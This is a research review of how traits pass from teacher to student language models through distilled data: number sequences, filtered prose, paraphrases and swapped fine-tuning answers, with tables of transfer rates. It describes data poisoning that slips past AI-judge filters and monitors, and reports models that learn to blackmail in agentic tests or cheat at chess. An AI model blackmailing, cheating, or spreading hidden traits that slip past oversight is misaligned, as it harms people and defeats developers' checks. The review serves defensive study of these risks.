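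In Pythia, students that shared the teacher's starting weights but had seen the training data in a different order gained more than students that shared only the data order, who did no better than students that shared neither. In OLMo, students that shared the teacher's starting weights but had trained on a different corpus did no better than students that shared neither the weights nor the corpus. Two models can therefore start from identical weights and still end up too different for the shared start to matter much.

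Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models, described as having different starting weights, had started from the same ones. They had to retrain two models to get a valid comparison. A developer who relied on published descriptions to find an unrelated teacher could mistakenly choose one that shares the student's starting weights.

Transfer may be easier between Pythia and OLMo than between most pairs, because they split text into tokens similarly. If transfer depends on matching output layers, as the experiments with digit networks suggest, a pair with very different tokenizers should transfer less. The effect between the two families extended beyond animals, and was also significant for six tree and color preferences pooled together, though not for every one on its own.

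### Strong teachers and receptive students

Some of the models Tang and colleagues tested were good teachers for several partners, and others were receptive students. The researchers had pretrained new copies of Pythia-160M with the same nominal settings, and one copy passed the dog preference strongly to the original but acquired little from it. Among three OLMo models trained on different corpora, the one trained on C4, a web-text collection, was a comparatively strong teacher to both others, and the one trained on Dolma acquired preferences readily from both others. These differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs. Between Pythia and OLMo, transfer was not significantly stronger in either direction on average.

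To separate the ability to transmit a preference from the ability to acquire one, the researchers took 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M (copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining), from steps 75,000 to 143,000. They trained every pairing of teacher and student checkpoints, which formed a grid. Repeating this for several sibling models and animals gave 13 grids.

Transfer was roughly the product of two scores, one for the teacher's checkpoint and one for the student's, so a low score for either was enough to keep transfer low. This product accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation within each grid. Adding a term for the distance between the two checkpoints raised that to between 95% and 98%. The checkpoint at step 85,000 was a better teacher than student. Its numbers gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave a fresh copy of the same checkpoint.

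The strength of the teacher's preference doesn't explain these differences. Teachers made from early checkpoints named the animal almost every time on test phrases, yet transfer was weak from one of these teachers to a student made from the same checkpoint. In later experiments, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. Teachers whose documents mentioned bears at the beginning were about as biased as those whose documents mentioned bears at the end, but they passed on much less of the preference.

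Given these results, a developer who trains a copy of the teacher's own base model on the teacher's data and sees no change can't conclude that the data are safe for every student. That base model may not pick up the trait easily, and a student with a different base model could still acquire it. Questioning the teacher directly isn't a reliable substitute, because teachers that give similar answers can differ greatly in how much they transmit. The developer would learn more by training the intended student on the data.

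The checkpoint grids compare stages in the training of a single model. They suggest why two separately trained models might behave asymmetrically, but don't show that the same scores would hold across families.

### When the student learns from probabilities

Changing the base model gave little protection in the on-policy experiments of Tang and colleagues. The teachers had been trained on invented documents that described the bear, or sometimes another animal, as everyone's favorite. They then graded text that the students had written, after a word filter had removed mentions of animals.

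Of 30 pairings between different models, 26 showed an average gain of at least two points, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. Most pairings were between Pythia models of different sizes, but some matched Pythia with AMD-OLMo-1B, or Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In all four failures, the teacher was a Pythia model with at least a billion weights and the student was Pythia-160M. Every pairing between Pythia and AMD-OLMo-1B therefore produced transfer.

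In 13 of the 30 pairings, students acquired more of the preference from the outside teacher than from a teacher built on their own base model. The difference was about 30 points when AMD-OLMo-1B taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. In five of those 13 pairings, the outside teacher had the weaker preference, so differences in the strength of the teachers' preferences can't fully explain the result. A separate comparison of Pythia-160M siblings also showed no consistent advantage for a shared base.

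Much of this transfer may be semantic. The student's text didn't mention animals, but the teacher's probabilities covered the full vocabulary the two models shared, including the word "bear". Suppose the student writes "The mug had a picture of a". A bear-loving teacher might give "bear" a 3% probability as the next word, while the student gives it 0.1%. Training the student to match the teacher then directly raises its probability for "bear", even if the word never appears in the text.

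Tang and colleagues tested how much depended on labels of this kind. They switched to a common variant of the method that trains on only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, and used the top ten. Tokens related to bears appeared in the biased teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's. They then removed the 43 single-token spellings of ten animals' names from the training signal. With Pythia-160M as the teacher, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control level when the student was also Pythia-160M, and almost disappeared when the student was Pythia-410M.

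Most of what reached the second model seems to have been the teacher's explicit preference for the word. Even the transfer that remained in the same-model case may not be purely non-semantic, because the researchers removed only animal names, and other tokens related to bears could have stayed in the training signal. But they ran the cross-model version of this test only from one Pythia model to a larger one, so the transfer from AMD-OLMo-1B may have a different explanation.

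The student's own text is a less likely source. As students of biased teachers acquired the preference, they began to write about the animal, so the word filter discarded about a quarter of their continuations, compared with about one in 25 for controls. An AI judge checked a sample of the rest and found a reference to the animal in 0.29% of these students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls'. Students that trained on real text with the teacher's probabilities also acquired the preference, so the transfer doesn't require the student to write the text.

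The risk to a developer is much the same whichever explanation is right. If the probabilities express the trait, filtering the text can't remove it, and choosing a teacher from another family doesn't help if that teacher has the trait. Masking the relevant words helps only if the developer already knows which trait to look for.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments behind the positive and negative results differed in several ways, including how many students they trained. Blank and colleagues trained six cross-family students with one recipe, whereas Tang and colleagues trained 5,520 between Pythia and OLMo and found a clear gain in 14% of them. If each of the six students independently had the same 14% chance of a clear gain, there would be about a 40% chance that none of them showed one. The null result is therefore compatible with the occasional transfer that the larger study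 found.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. Blank and colleagues counted how often a student named the animal, and a rise in probability from 0.01% to 0.1% would hardly show up in 5,000 answers. Tang and colleagues measured the probability directly. Feng and colleagues used both methods in their wider study and report that the probability changes before the count does, and that it can reveal a shift in students that never name the animal when asked.

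The studies also differ in how long the students trained. In the Pythia experiments, transfer between different models was still rising at the last measurement, after 25,000 steps or 20 passes over the data. Same-model transfer peaked much earlier, between 3,750 and 12,500 steps. Blank and colleagues used two passes, which would be 2,500 steps in the Pythia setup. A short run can therefore show much of the same-model effect but very little of the effect between models.

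Longer training rarely changed which student had the stronger preference. Tang and colleagues made 72 comparisons in which they trained two students on the same Pythia numbers, one with the teacher's base and one with a different base. In 70 of them, the student with the teacher's base had the stronger preference at every measured step. In the other two, the student with a different base overtook it late in training. Extended training also damaged the Pythia students' general ability to predict text, so some of the largest gains may have occurred in students that nobody would want to use. This is less of a concern for OLMo, where cross-model transfer peaked after 5,625 steps and training barely affected general ability.

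More unique examples also strengthen transfer, even when teacher and student share a base, so a weak signal between families probably needs more of them. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student with the same base, trained on the teacher's number sequences, began to follow this rule only after about 3.4 million examples, so an experiment that stopped at 10,000 would have missed the transfer.

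When students in that experiment trained on the teacher's probabilities, about 90,000 sequences were enough to make them give French answers to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name. Probabilities carry more information per example than sampled text, which also helps to explain why on-policy students acquired preferences so quickly. In Tang and colleagues' same-model runs, every student had a stronger preference than its control after about 5,000 samples. Results from training on probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what a student will pick up from text alone.

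The effect of model size is harder to judge. Most of the positive results with numbers come from small base models, and the clearest null results come from chat models with around seven billion weights. But Llama-3.1-8B acquired a preference from Qwen's numbers, so transfer between families is not limited to very small models. Nobody has repeated the search over thousands of recipes with models of that size, and the recipes that Tang and colleagues found for Pythia might not work on them.

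### How much transfer remains

For students trained on numbers as text, the two main positive studies agree fairly well on how much of the effect survives a change of family. Between Qwen and Llama, well under a tenth survived. In the small models, the median gain for dogs among exceedances fell from 49.0 points with the same model to 2.5 between families, about a twentieth. The share of students with such a gain also fell, from 96% to 14%, so the average gain over all students must have fallen by a larger factor than this median.

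Typical values understate the risk in an unlucky case. The largest gain between Pythia and OLMo was 18.9 points, and one student of a Pythia sibling with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points. These are the most extreme of thousands of runs, and an ordinary developer is unlikely to choose such a combination by accident. Someone trying to plant a trait could search for one, but would need to know a lot about the student and how its developer planned to train it.

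Changing the teacher's family did not reduce transfer comparably when students trained on soft labels (the teacher's output probabilities). Students sometimes acquired more of a trait from a teacher in another family than from one built on their own base model, so a developer who trains on soft labels shouldn't rely on a change of family to protect against the teacher's traits.

A remainder of a few percent is harmless if the trait is mentioning cats too often, but not if it is sabotaging code. The cross-family evidence from number sequences comes almost entirely from harmless preferences, and it isn't clear that more complex behavior would transfer at the same rate. In *Beyond Owls*, students that learned from a cheating teacher's probabilities over number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of their chess games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Those students had the same base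 model as their teacher, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with a student from another family.

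## What still passes between families through wording and style?

A teacher writing ordinary prose chooses what to mention, which examples to give and what tone to take, while number sequences leave little room for such choices. These choices can hint at a trait without naming it, and a student from any family can learn from the hints. In experiments with prose, students from other families have often picked up a teacher's preferences about as strongly as students built on the teacher's own base model.

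### Preferences that survived filtering

The first consistent evidence came from LASR Labs, an AI safety research program. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), Andrew Draganov, Andi Bhongade and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday instructions while prompted to favor Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They deleted answers that referred to the subject. An AI judge given the subject then checked each remaining answer three times, and they deleted any answer it flagged even once.

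Four students trained on the remaining answers: Gemma 3 12B (the teacher's own model), the smaller Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B. Before training, the students almost never named the subject as their favorite leader, place or religion. After training, all of them sometimes did, and Qwen seemed as susceptible as Gemma 3 12B. Control students trained on answers from a Gemma without the prompt didn't acquire the preferences.

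Some students came to prefer something close to what their teacher favored. Students of the pro-Stalin teacher often preferred Lenin, and some students of the pro-UK teacher preferred Ireland. After the AI judge filtered the pro-Catholic data, students tended to name Eastern Orthodoxy. The researchers didn't count these near misses as successes. They concluded that stricter filtering reduced the transfer's precision more than its strength.

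In *Phantom Transfer*, the same group (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma's answers also changed GPT-4.1, a commercial model. In a run that used a random 90% of the pro-Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favorite, while control students stayed near zero. Transfer also worked with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, except for Stalin, possibly because GPT-4.1 wouldn't play a Stalin admirer.

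They then trained three more students on 20,000 of Gemma 3's answers for each subject. The table gives the share of the students' answers that named the subject. The control students never named it.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher's gave no consistent protection. The pro-Reagan data had the least effect on Gemma 4, the only student that shares the teacher's brand name. Qwen was the student most susceptible to the Reagan preference and least susceptible to the Catholicism preference, so a developer couldn't have identified a generally resistant student by testing only one preference. Draganov and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs enough times to test individual results for significance, so small differences between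 results are weak evidence.

When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote data favoring each of 30 public figures, Gemma 3 students of three sizes became more likely to name many of them. This happened for more figures in the larger students, so greater size did not protect them. Figures that a student already favored tended to gain the most, although this pattern was noisy in the largest student.

### A hidden signal or faint associations?

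If a hidden signal transmitted these preferences, the results would undermine the idea that model-specific patterns rarely cross between families. But the preferences may instead have spread through faint associations, which would show how little meaning a student needs to pick them up. The LASR Labs researchers acknowledged from the start that their data were not strictly subliminal. Some surviving answers had recognizable associations with the subject. For example, the pro-Catholic teacher compared a homework assignment to "a thorny crown", and the pro-UK teacher described winter as "a grey, tweed cloak".

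One commenter on the post proposed calling these examples "subtle generalization" and reserving "subliminal learning" for the effect that doesn't cross between models. This was partly for a practical reason: a monitor built on another base model could in principle recognize an association that all models share, but might be unable to detect a signal that depends on the teacher's own weights. Another commenter pointed out that tweed cloaks really are more popular in the UK. A link that exists in the world should transfer between models, unlike one that exists only inside a particular network.

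The first commenter guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 could identify the favored subject from the data more than 20% of the time. Another commenter ran a quick test. They gave Opus the post with the subjects blanked out and 1,000 answers from each dataset, without the examples the post had called overt. Opus identified the UK and New York City. It guessed Russia for the Stalin data, which was close, and failed on Catholicism and Reagan.

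The researchers replied that they had run a harder version of the test, in which they told Claude only that the data might be poisoned. Of the three datasets on which Opus had done well, Claude identified only the Stalin trait correctly. It suspected that the New York data promoted hallucinations and that the UK data made the model worse at design tasks. After seeing these results, the commenter who had expected Opus to succeed became much less optimistic about simple AI monitors. Both tests used very few attempts, but they suggest that a good reader can sometimes find the trait, particularly if it knows what kind of trait to look for.

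A simple calculation shows how a whole dataset can reveal something that no single answer does. Suppose a neutral teacher calls gold the color of joy 20% of the time and a pro-Catholic teacher does so 30% of the time. These numbers are invented. An answer of "gold" is 1.5 times as likely to come from the pro-Catholic teacher, while any other answer is 0.875 times as likely. If the data do come from the pro-Catholic teacher, each answer typically multiplies the odds in favor of that teacher by

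1.5^0.3 × 0.875^0.7 ≈ 1.03

This is far too little to justify deleting an answer. But 1,000 independent answers with the same tilt would together typically multiply the odds by more than a trillion. A student trains on all of them, so it can learn the tilt even when a judge that reads them one by one finds nothing wrong. A person or model reading the whole dataset could also detect the tilt, but only with a good idea of how a neutral teacher would have answered.

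In a later post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues argued that the overt examples couldn't explain the transfer. They had used a fully informed AI judge to remove anything that might relate to the subject, and separately had another model paraphrase every answer. Students still acquired the preferences in both cases. The researchers concluded that the signal wasn't confined to answers visibly connected to the subject and didn't depend on exact phrasing alone, and wrote that "we don't actually know what the poison is".

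Both results are still compatible with faint associations. The judge may have removed the clearest cues and left thousands of weaker ones. The paraphraser changed the words but kept most of the content, so a teacher's choice of example or metaphor could have survived. The paraphrasing result is harder to reconcile with a signal tied to the teacher's own network, because a different model chose the final words. The near misses also favor an explanation based on meaning, since any model trained on text about these subjects would associate Lenin with Stalin and Eastern Orthodoxy with Catholicism.

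The researchers' best evidence against the view that associations in the text explain the whole effect came from steering vectors. They used one to give a Gemma teacher a preference and didn't filter its answers, some of which expressed the preference openly. Even so, students usually named the subject or a close neighbor less than 20% of the time. If associations were the whole explanation, this text should have worked better than the less obvious text from a prompted teacher. But a steered model may express a preference differently from a prompted one, for instance by repeating a few stock phrases, so the two kinds of text may have differed in other ways too. The result does differ from what happens with numbers. George Morgulis and John Hewitt found that number sequences from a steered teacher passed on its preference, and Feng and colleagues reproduced this.

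In the post *Phantom transfer works via extremely subtle semantic cues*, Helena Casademunt and colleagues examined the data and reached the conclusion in the title. As Feng and colleagues summarize this line of work, the filtered answers keep traces of the preference that AI judges and people can often identify by reading. This agrees with their own test on the Catholicism data, where filtering with a second judge roughly halved the transfer in the lowest-rank LoRA setting and reduced it further in a setting with many more trainable weights. The test can't show whether the remaining transfer came from still fainter cues or from something else.

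Draganov and colleagues found further evidence that single answers carry some readable meaning. They trained a small Gemma model to sort answers into five groups, one for each of four subjects and one for ordinary answers. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then used it to filter the data for GPT-4.1 Mini, keeping only the answers it labeled ordinary. Compared with removing a random tenth of the data, this reduced mentions of Stalin from 59% to zero and of Catholicism from 66% to 34%, but mentions of the UK stayed at 36%. A real defender would lack the labeled examples of the trait needed to train such a filter.

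The authors have since moved closer to their critics' position. *Phantom Transfer* now suggests that models learn common associations during pretraining, which link "subtle patterns of wording and framing" to the subjects. This explanation predicts that answers to open-ended requests will transmit more of the preference than answers to narrower ones, because open-ended requests give the teacher more choices, and they did. The paper still treats the exact cause as an open question. In the discussion of the later post, one of the researchers said that an answer should let someone recognize tampered data without knowing the subject in advance. Faint associations are the best explanation so far, but they don't yet give developers a way to do this.

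### Learning the teacher's name from its style

A student can also acquire a false belief about which model it is. Researchers tested this by collecting several commercial models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions. They removed the few examples that mentioned a model, a company or AI in general. They then fine-tuned students from other families on each set of answers, and trained control students on answers that people had written to the same questions. They asked the students 22 questions about their identity, such as who had made them, eight times each.

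Before instruction training, the OLMo-3-32B base model claimed to be Claude in 4.0% of its answers. The rate was 2.8% after training on human answers, 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, and 54.0% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 5. The model claimed to be GPT in 45.5% of its answers after training on human answers and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

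The likely explanation is that OLMo was pretrained on text about these models and text they wrote. Its pretraining data contain 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT but only 65,831 of DeepSeek. A base model trained on many conversations with Claude can learn what Claude's answers look like and that their writer calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning on more answers in that style then makes the model more likely to call itself Claude, even though the name never appears in the fine-tuning examples.

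Two other observations support this explanation. Across nine base models, the effect was larger in those with more recent pretraining data. Pythia, whose data predate ChatGPT, was the only one whose claims to be GPT did not increase significantly after training on GPT-4o's answers. Students also tended to name an older and more widely discussed model than the one that had taught them. For example, a Qwen student of Claude Sonnet 4 introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An association learned from older pretraining text would lead a student to name its teacher's predecessor, whereas a hidden signature of the actual teacher would not obviously do so.

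The cross-family defense may therefore weaken over time. In the number experiments, transfer depends mostly on how similar the teacher's network is to the student's, but transfer through wording and style depends on what the student learned about the teacher in pretraining. Newer base models are trained on more text by and about other AI systems. A famous outside teacher with a distinctive style could pass on its name more easily than an obscure one.

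Instruction-tuned students gave less consistent results. DeepSeek-V3.1 and a large Qwen3.5 model showed the strongest effects, while Nvidia's Nemotron models showed little. Some developers may have trained their models more firmly to give their own names, which would explain why two base models changed much more than their instruction-tuned versions. The experiment used one training run per condition, so small differences between models are unreliable.

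To separate style from content, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English and remove the formatting. A list of territories by country became sentences such as "Brazil have many cities." They used the rewritten answers to train the three instruction-tuned students that had shown the largest effects. In two of them, the rewriting removed nearly all the increase in claims to be Claude. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 percentage points of its original 66-point increase, so it may also have relied on the substance of the answers.

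The rewriting changed both the style and which model had chosen the words. It therefore shows that most of the effect in two students required the original wording and formatting, but it doesn't show which of their features mattered.

A student that adopts another model's name doesn't necessarily adopt its opinions. The large Qwen3.5 model claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But when the researchers asked the Claude-trained model 20 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, it still asserted the Chinese government's position far more often than Claude did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about the island, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in all five of its answers.

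This test covered only one set of opinions, which Qwen's earlier training may have made hard to change, and the student called itself Claude in fewer than half of its answers. Still, whether a student gets its own name right isn't proof of whether the teacher's other traits have transferred.

### When one model imitates another

If students infer their identity from style, a teacher that imitates another model should pass on the imitated model's name. A follow-up experiment tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as teachers. Each answered the same 1,000 questions while imitating each of the other two. The prompt either named the model to imitate or gave three anonymous examples of its answers. The students were Qwen3.5-35B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, for a total of 36 combinations of teacher, imitated model, prompt type and student.

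The researchers measured style with a classifier that could tell the three teachers' normal answers apart 82% of the time. When a teacher imitated another model, the classifier's score for that model rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points. Students trained on the imitations also wrote more like the imitated model on new questions, raising its score by an average of 10.6 points. This shift was larger in students whose teachers had imitated the model more successfully.

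Students trained on a teacher's imitation of another model claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than students trained on the same teacher's normal answers (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). They still claimed to be the model that wrote the answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. A student of Gemini's GPT-like answers would therefore write more like GPT without claiming to be GPT more often. Two additional training runs per student for that pairing gave the same result.

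The imitations were incomplete, however. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the classifier still attributed the student's writing to the actual teacher more than to either of the others. Enough of that teacher's style may therefore have remained for the students to identify the teacher. But larger shifts in style did not produce larger shifts in identity, as they should have if identity simply followed the style that the classifier measured.

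The comparison with human answers also exaggerates how much identity came from the teacher. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS and DeepSeek less likely to give their own names, and human answers had a larger effect than AI-written ones. So GPT-OSS may have claimed to be GPT more often than its control partly because it had kept more of its own identity. The 0.3-point result avoids this problem because both groups of students learned from the same teacher.

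DeepSeek was again a partial exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, DeepSeek's identity claims moved from Gemini toward Claude, and they moved further when the prompt named Claude than when it gave examples. The examples had changed the writing style more, so even here style alone doesn't explain the result. The choice of content may affect DeepSeek more than the other students, which would also fit the caveman test result.

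Asking a teacher to write in another voice is therefore a poor way to remove its traces, because the most visible features of its style can change while other signs of the real writer remain.

### Paraphrasing by a third model

A developer could instead have a third model reword a cross-family teacher's answers before the student trains on them. Draganov and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer from the Gemma teacher. The table shows how often the students then named the exact subject the teacher favored. For comparison, it also shows the results of removing a random tenth of the data and of removing everything a fully informed AI judge flagged.

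| Student | Subject | Random tenth removed | Judge's filter | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

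Averaged over the eight rows, the rate was 58% with random removal, 51% with the judge's filter and 36% with paraphrasing. Paraphrasing removed nearly two-fifths of the effect on average and more than two-thirds for Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call the reductions marginal. It was unreliable, though, and mentions of the UK rose in the smaller model. Some of the reduction may also reflect more answers that were close to the target. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 named Stalin 8% of the time, but it named Stalin or a related figure 37% of the time.

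The paper's examples suggest why paraphrasing only partly works. The pro-UK teacher listed "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." as things people forget for a party. The paraphraser changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", which removed a British expression but kept the same items. If a teacher's preference affects which items, colors or metaphors it chooses, a faithful paraphrase will usually preserve those choices. A one-word answer such as "Gold" leaves the paraphraser almost nothing to change.

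The caveman rewriting removed more of the identity effect in two of three students, but it damaged the text far more, leaving a style that no developer would want an assistant to learn. It also targeted a different trait, which seems to depend heavily on style, so its success doesn't show that drastic rewriting would remove a preference expressed through the choice of content.

Paraphrasing can also add traits, because the paraphraser writes the data the student trains on. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested this with GPT-4.1 nano as both paraphraser and student. They prompted the paraphraser to love an animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects several times each. They discarded paraphrases that mentioned the animal or that an AI judge did not rate as faithful. The control student trained on paraphrases from the same model without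 the prompt.

The trained student's preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than the control's, and its preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The increases for wolves and elephants were between two and three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the student was trained on sentences insulting dolphins that a dolphin-loving model had faithfully reworded, its preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher than the control's. A second judge found softened or reversed criticism in fewer than 0.5% of these paraphrases, so a more favorable meaning is unlikely to explain the effect.

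These results look more like transfer through model-specific patterns than through associations, because the paraphraser had little control over the content. But Gisler and colleagues tested only a student that shared the paraphraser's base model, so they couldn't tell whether the preference would transfer to a model from another family.

A separate experiment tested whether a tendency to give harmful advice passes within and between model families. Researchers had a Llama-3.1-8B model with this tendency paraphrase a set of ordinary answers, and an AI judge removed the paraphrases that seemed misaligned. A Llama student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to 5.5% of test questions, up from 0.3% before training. The effects between Llama and Qwen were minimal. Qwen's paraphrases somewhat increased misalignment in a Llama student, but Llama's paraphrases didn't increase it in a Qwen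 student. The answers that passed the filter scored only about 80 out of 100 for alignment on average, so some visible signs of misalignment may have remained in the text.

The choice of paraphraser therefore matters as much as the choice of teacher. If a developer collects answers from an outside teacher and then paraphrases them with a copy of the student's own base model, the student again learns from a model that shares its base, which the outside teacher was supposed to prevent. If that copy has an unwanted trait, even accurate paraphrases could pass it on. In Gisler and colleagues' controls, paraphrases from a model without the added preference didn't significantly change the student's preference for dolphins or eagles, so the danger comes from the paraphraser's traits, not from paraphrasing itself.

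A safer paraphraser would lack the trait and have a different base model from the student. It could weaken cues in the original teacher's wording, which can reach a student even from another family. It would have less effect on the teacher's choice of content, and the student might pick up the paraphraser's style or name instead. If the developer has the original prompts, a trusted model could answer them from scratch, which would replace the content as well as the wording. The LASR Labs researchers mention this alternative but note that it isn't always possible, for example when the developer needs abilities that only the original teacher has.

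## Do behavioral traits disappear when another model writes the data?

Having another model write the training data can remove a behavioral trait, but mainly when that model doesn't have the trait. Tendencies to blackmail people, deny facts about China and cheat on programming tasks have all passed from teachers to students in different model families, sometimes through answers with no obvious connection to the behavior.

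### Three traits of Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The released versions also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The released and SFT-only versions behaved very similarly on tests of cheating, unsafe answers and other safety-relevant behavior. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families, but it made the example answers an obvious place to look for the source of a trait in Gemini.

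In the follow-up study, Google DeepMind measured the three traits described earlier: negative emotion under repeated criticism, doubt about the date, and blackmail. An AI judge rated the emotion in the model's replies from 0 to 10. The team also gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it questioned the year. In the blackmail test, a model working as an agent can use a person's secret as leverage.

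If the example answers cause a trait, changing them should change the trait even when the student and the prompts stay the same. The team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The answers came from four sources: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and the original Olmo data, which also came from outside models.

Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail, while students trained on the Olmo data largely did not. The Kimi and GLM students fit the same pattern, in which students' scores roughly followed their teachers' scores. Students consistently doubted the date less than their teachers did, but they blackmailed more.

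Olmo 3 doesn't blackmail, but probably only because it rarely notices the opportunity. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and was the least likely to act on it when it did, so the same explanation doesn't work for the student.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's, but hardly depended on which model answered them. Gemini's usual prompts may include some that provoke frustrated answers, or Olmo's may give a student too little guidance on how to respond to repeated criticism. Some of the trait also seems to come from pretraining, because an Olmo base trained on the Olmo data showed significantly less negative emotion than the Gemini base trained on the same data. A new teacher can't be expected to remove a trait the student had before fine-tuning.

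Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights despite their shared name, so the team counts the transfer of blackmail and date doubt as evidence against subliminal learning. This is reasonable, although different initial weights did not always block transfer completely in the number experiments. The team also doubts that the student learned to be Gemini and adopted everything that goes with that identity, because the three traits would then have changed together.

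### Replacing answers works better than deleting them

Random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's answers gave intermediate amounts of both traits, so the team looked for particular answers that mattered more than others. They guessed at several categories. For blackmail, the informative one was role-play, meaning the 540 prompts for which either source's answer played a character. For date doubt, it was the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. The same pattern appeared for both traits:

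| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo data | Olmo data | Largely not |
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| Olmo data | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes |

Gemini's answers to about 5% of the prompts were enough to produce blackmail. Replacing the answers to just those prompts prevented it, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

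This makes sense if a student has to work out how to behave in situations its training data don't cover. After the deletion, the student had no examples of role-play, so it generalized from the more than 9,000 other Gemini answers. After the replacement, it had 540 examples of how a different model handles role-play. The team can't tell whether the remaining answers contain milder versions of the trait or suggest a whole character that has the trait.

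The role-play result also suggests why Gemini blackmails. The team thinks Gemini tends to play along with fictional situations, and the blackmail test is a dramatic and rather implausible one. A filter that looked for threats or coercion in the training data would not have selected the role-play prompts.

Blackmail was easy to bring back with a small amount of Gemini data. Google DeepMind also tried prompts that either source had refused and prompts where an answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these other categories changed date doubt more than their size would predict, but almost all of them affected blackmail. Blackmail increased even when Gemini's answers were used only for 89 refused prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and the rest of the data came from Olmo. A developer who moves most of the data to an outside teacher but keeps the old teacher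 for a few sensitive prompts could therefore keep the trait as well.

The team calls these results preliminary, and all of the swaps used one student base and the same 10,000 prompts.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

An independent researcher repeated the work with downloadable models, using teachers and students from different families. The Gemma-to-Qwen distress experiment described earlier was one of three in this replication. In each, the researcher used LoRA to train the student on one teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo fine-tuning data, then tested the student for that teacher's trait.

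The Qwen student's distress was milder than Gemma's, with mostly low scores and occasional lines such as "I am losing my mind". The researcher considered whether the student had come to believe it was Gemma and was imitating what it had learned about Gemma's behavior in pretraining. To test this, the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name from the training data. The resulting student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as distressed.

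This seems to conflict with the Gemini study, where the teacher hardly affected negative emotion. Both studies took their prompts from the same collection, so the prompts probably don't explain the difference. The replication compared a Llama teacher with one of the most easily distressed models available, chosen for that reason. The four sources in the Gemini study may have differed less from one another. The Gemini base model also seems to have acquired some of the trait in pretraining, which would leave less for a teacher to change.

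Gemma 4 31B, the teacher for blackmail, blackmails in nearly every run of the test. A student built on Qwen3.5-9B's base almost never did, with rates of 0% to 1% in 90 runs per condition. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model that already had chat training, went from 4.7% to 26% after training on the same kind of data, with rates between 21% and 31% across three training runs. The increase appeared almost entirely in the version of the test that gives the model an explicit goal of serving American interests, which conflicts with its situation.

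It isn't clear why Qwen resisted. The researcher first suspected that it couldn't use the email tool and reason about the scenario well enough, but Nemotron also used the tool inconsistently, and both students engaged with the story. In one run, Qwen labeled the emails about an affair as personal and ignored them. Nemotron sometimes considered using the affair as leverage even when it decided not to. A smaller Llama student also showed almost no blackmail, but its answers were often too incoherent to interpret. A developer who had tested Gemma's data only on Qwen would have wrongly concluded that the data was safe for Nemotron.

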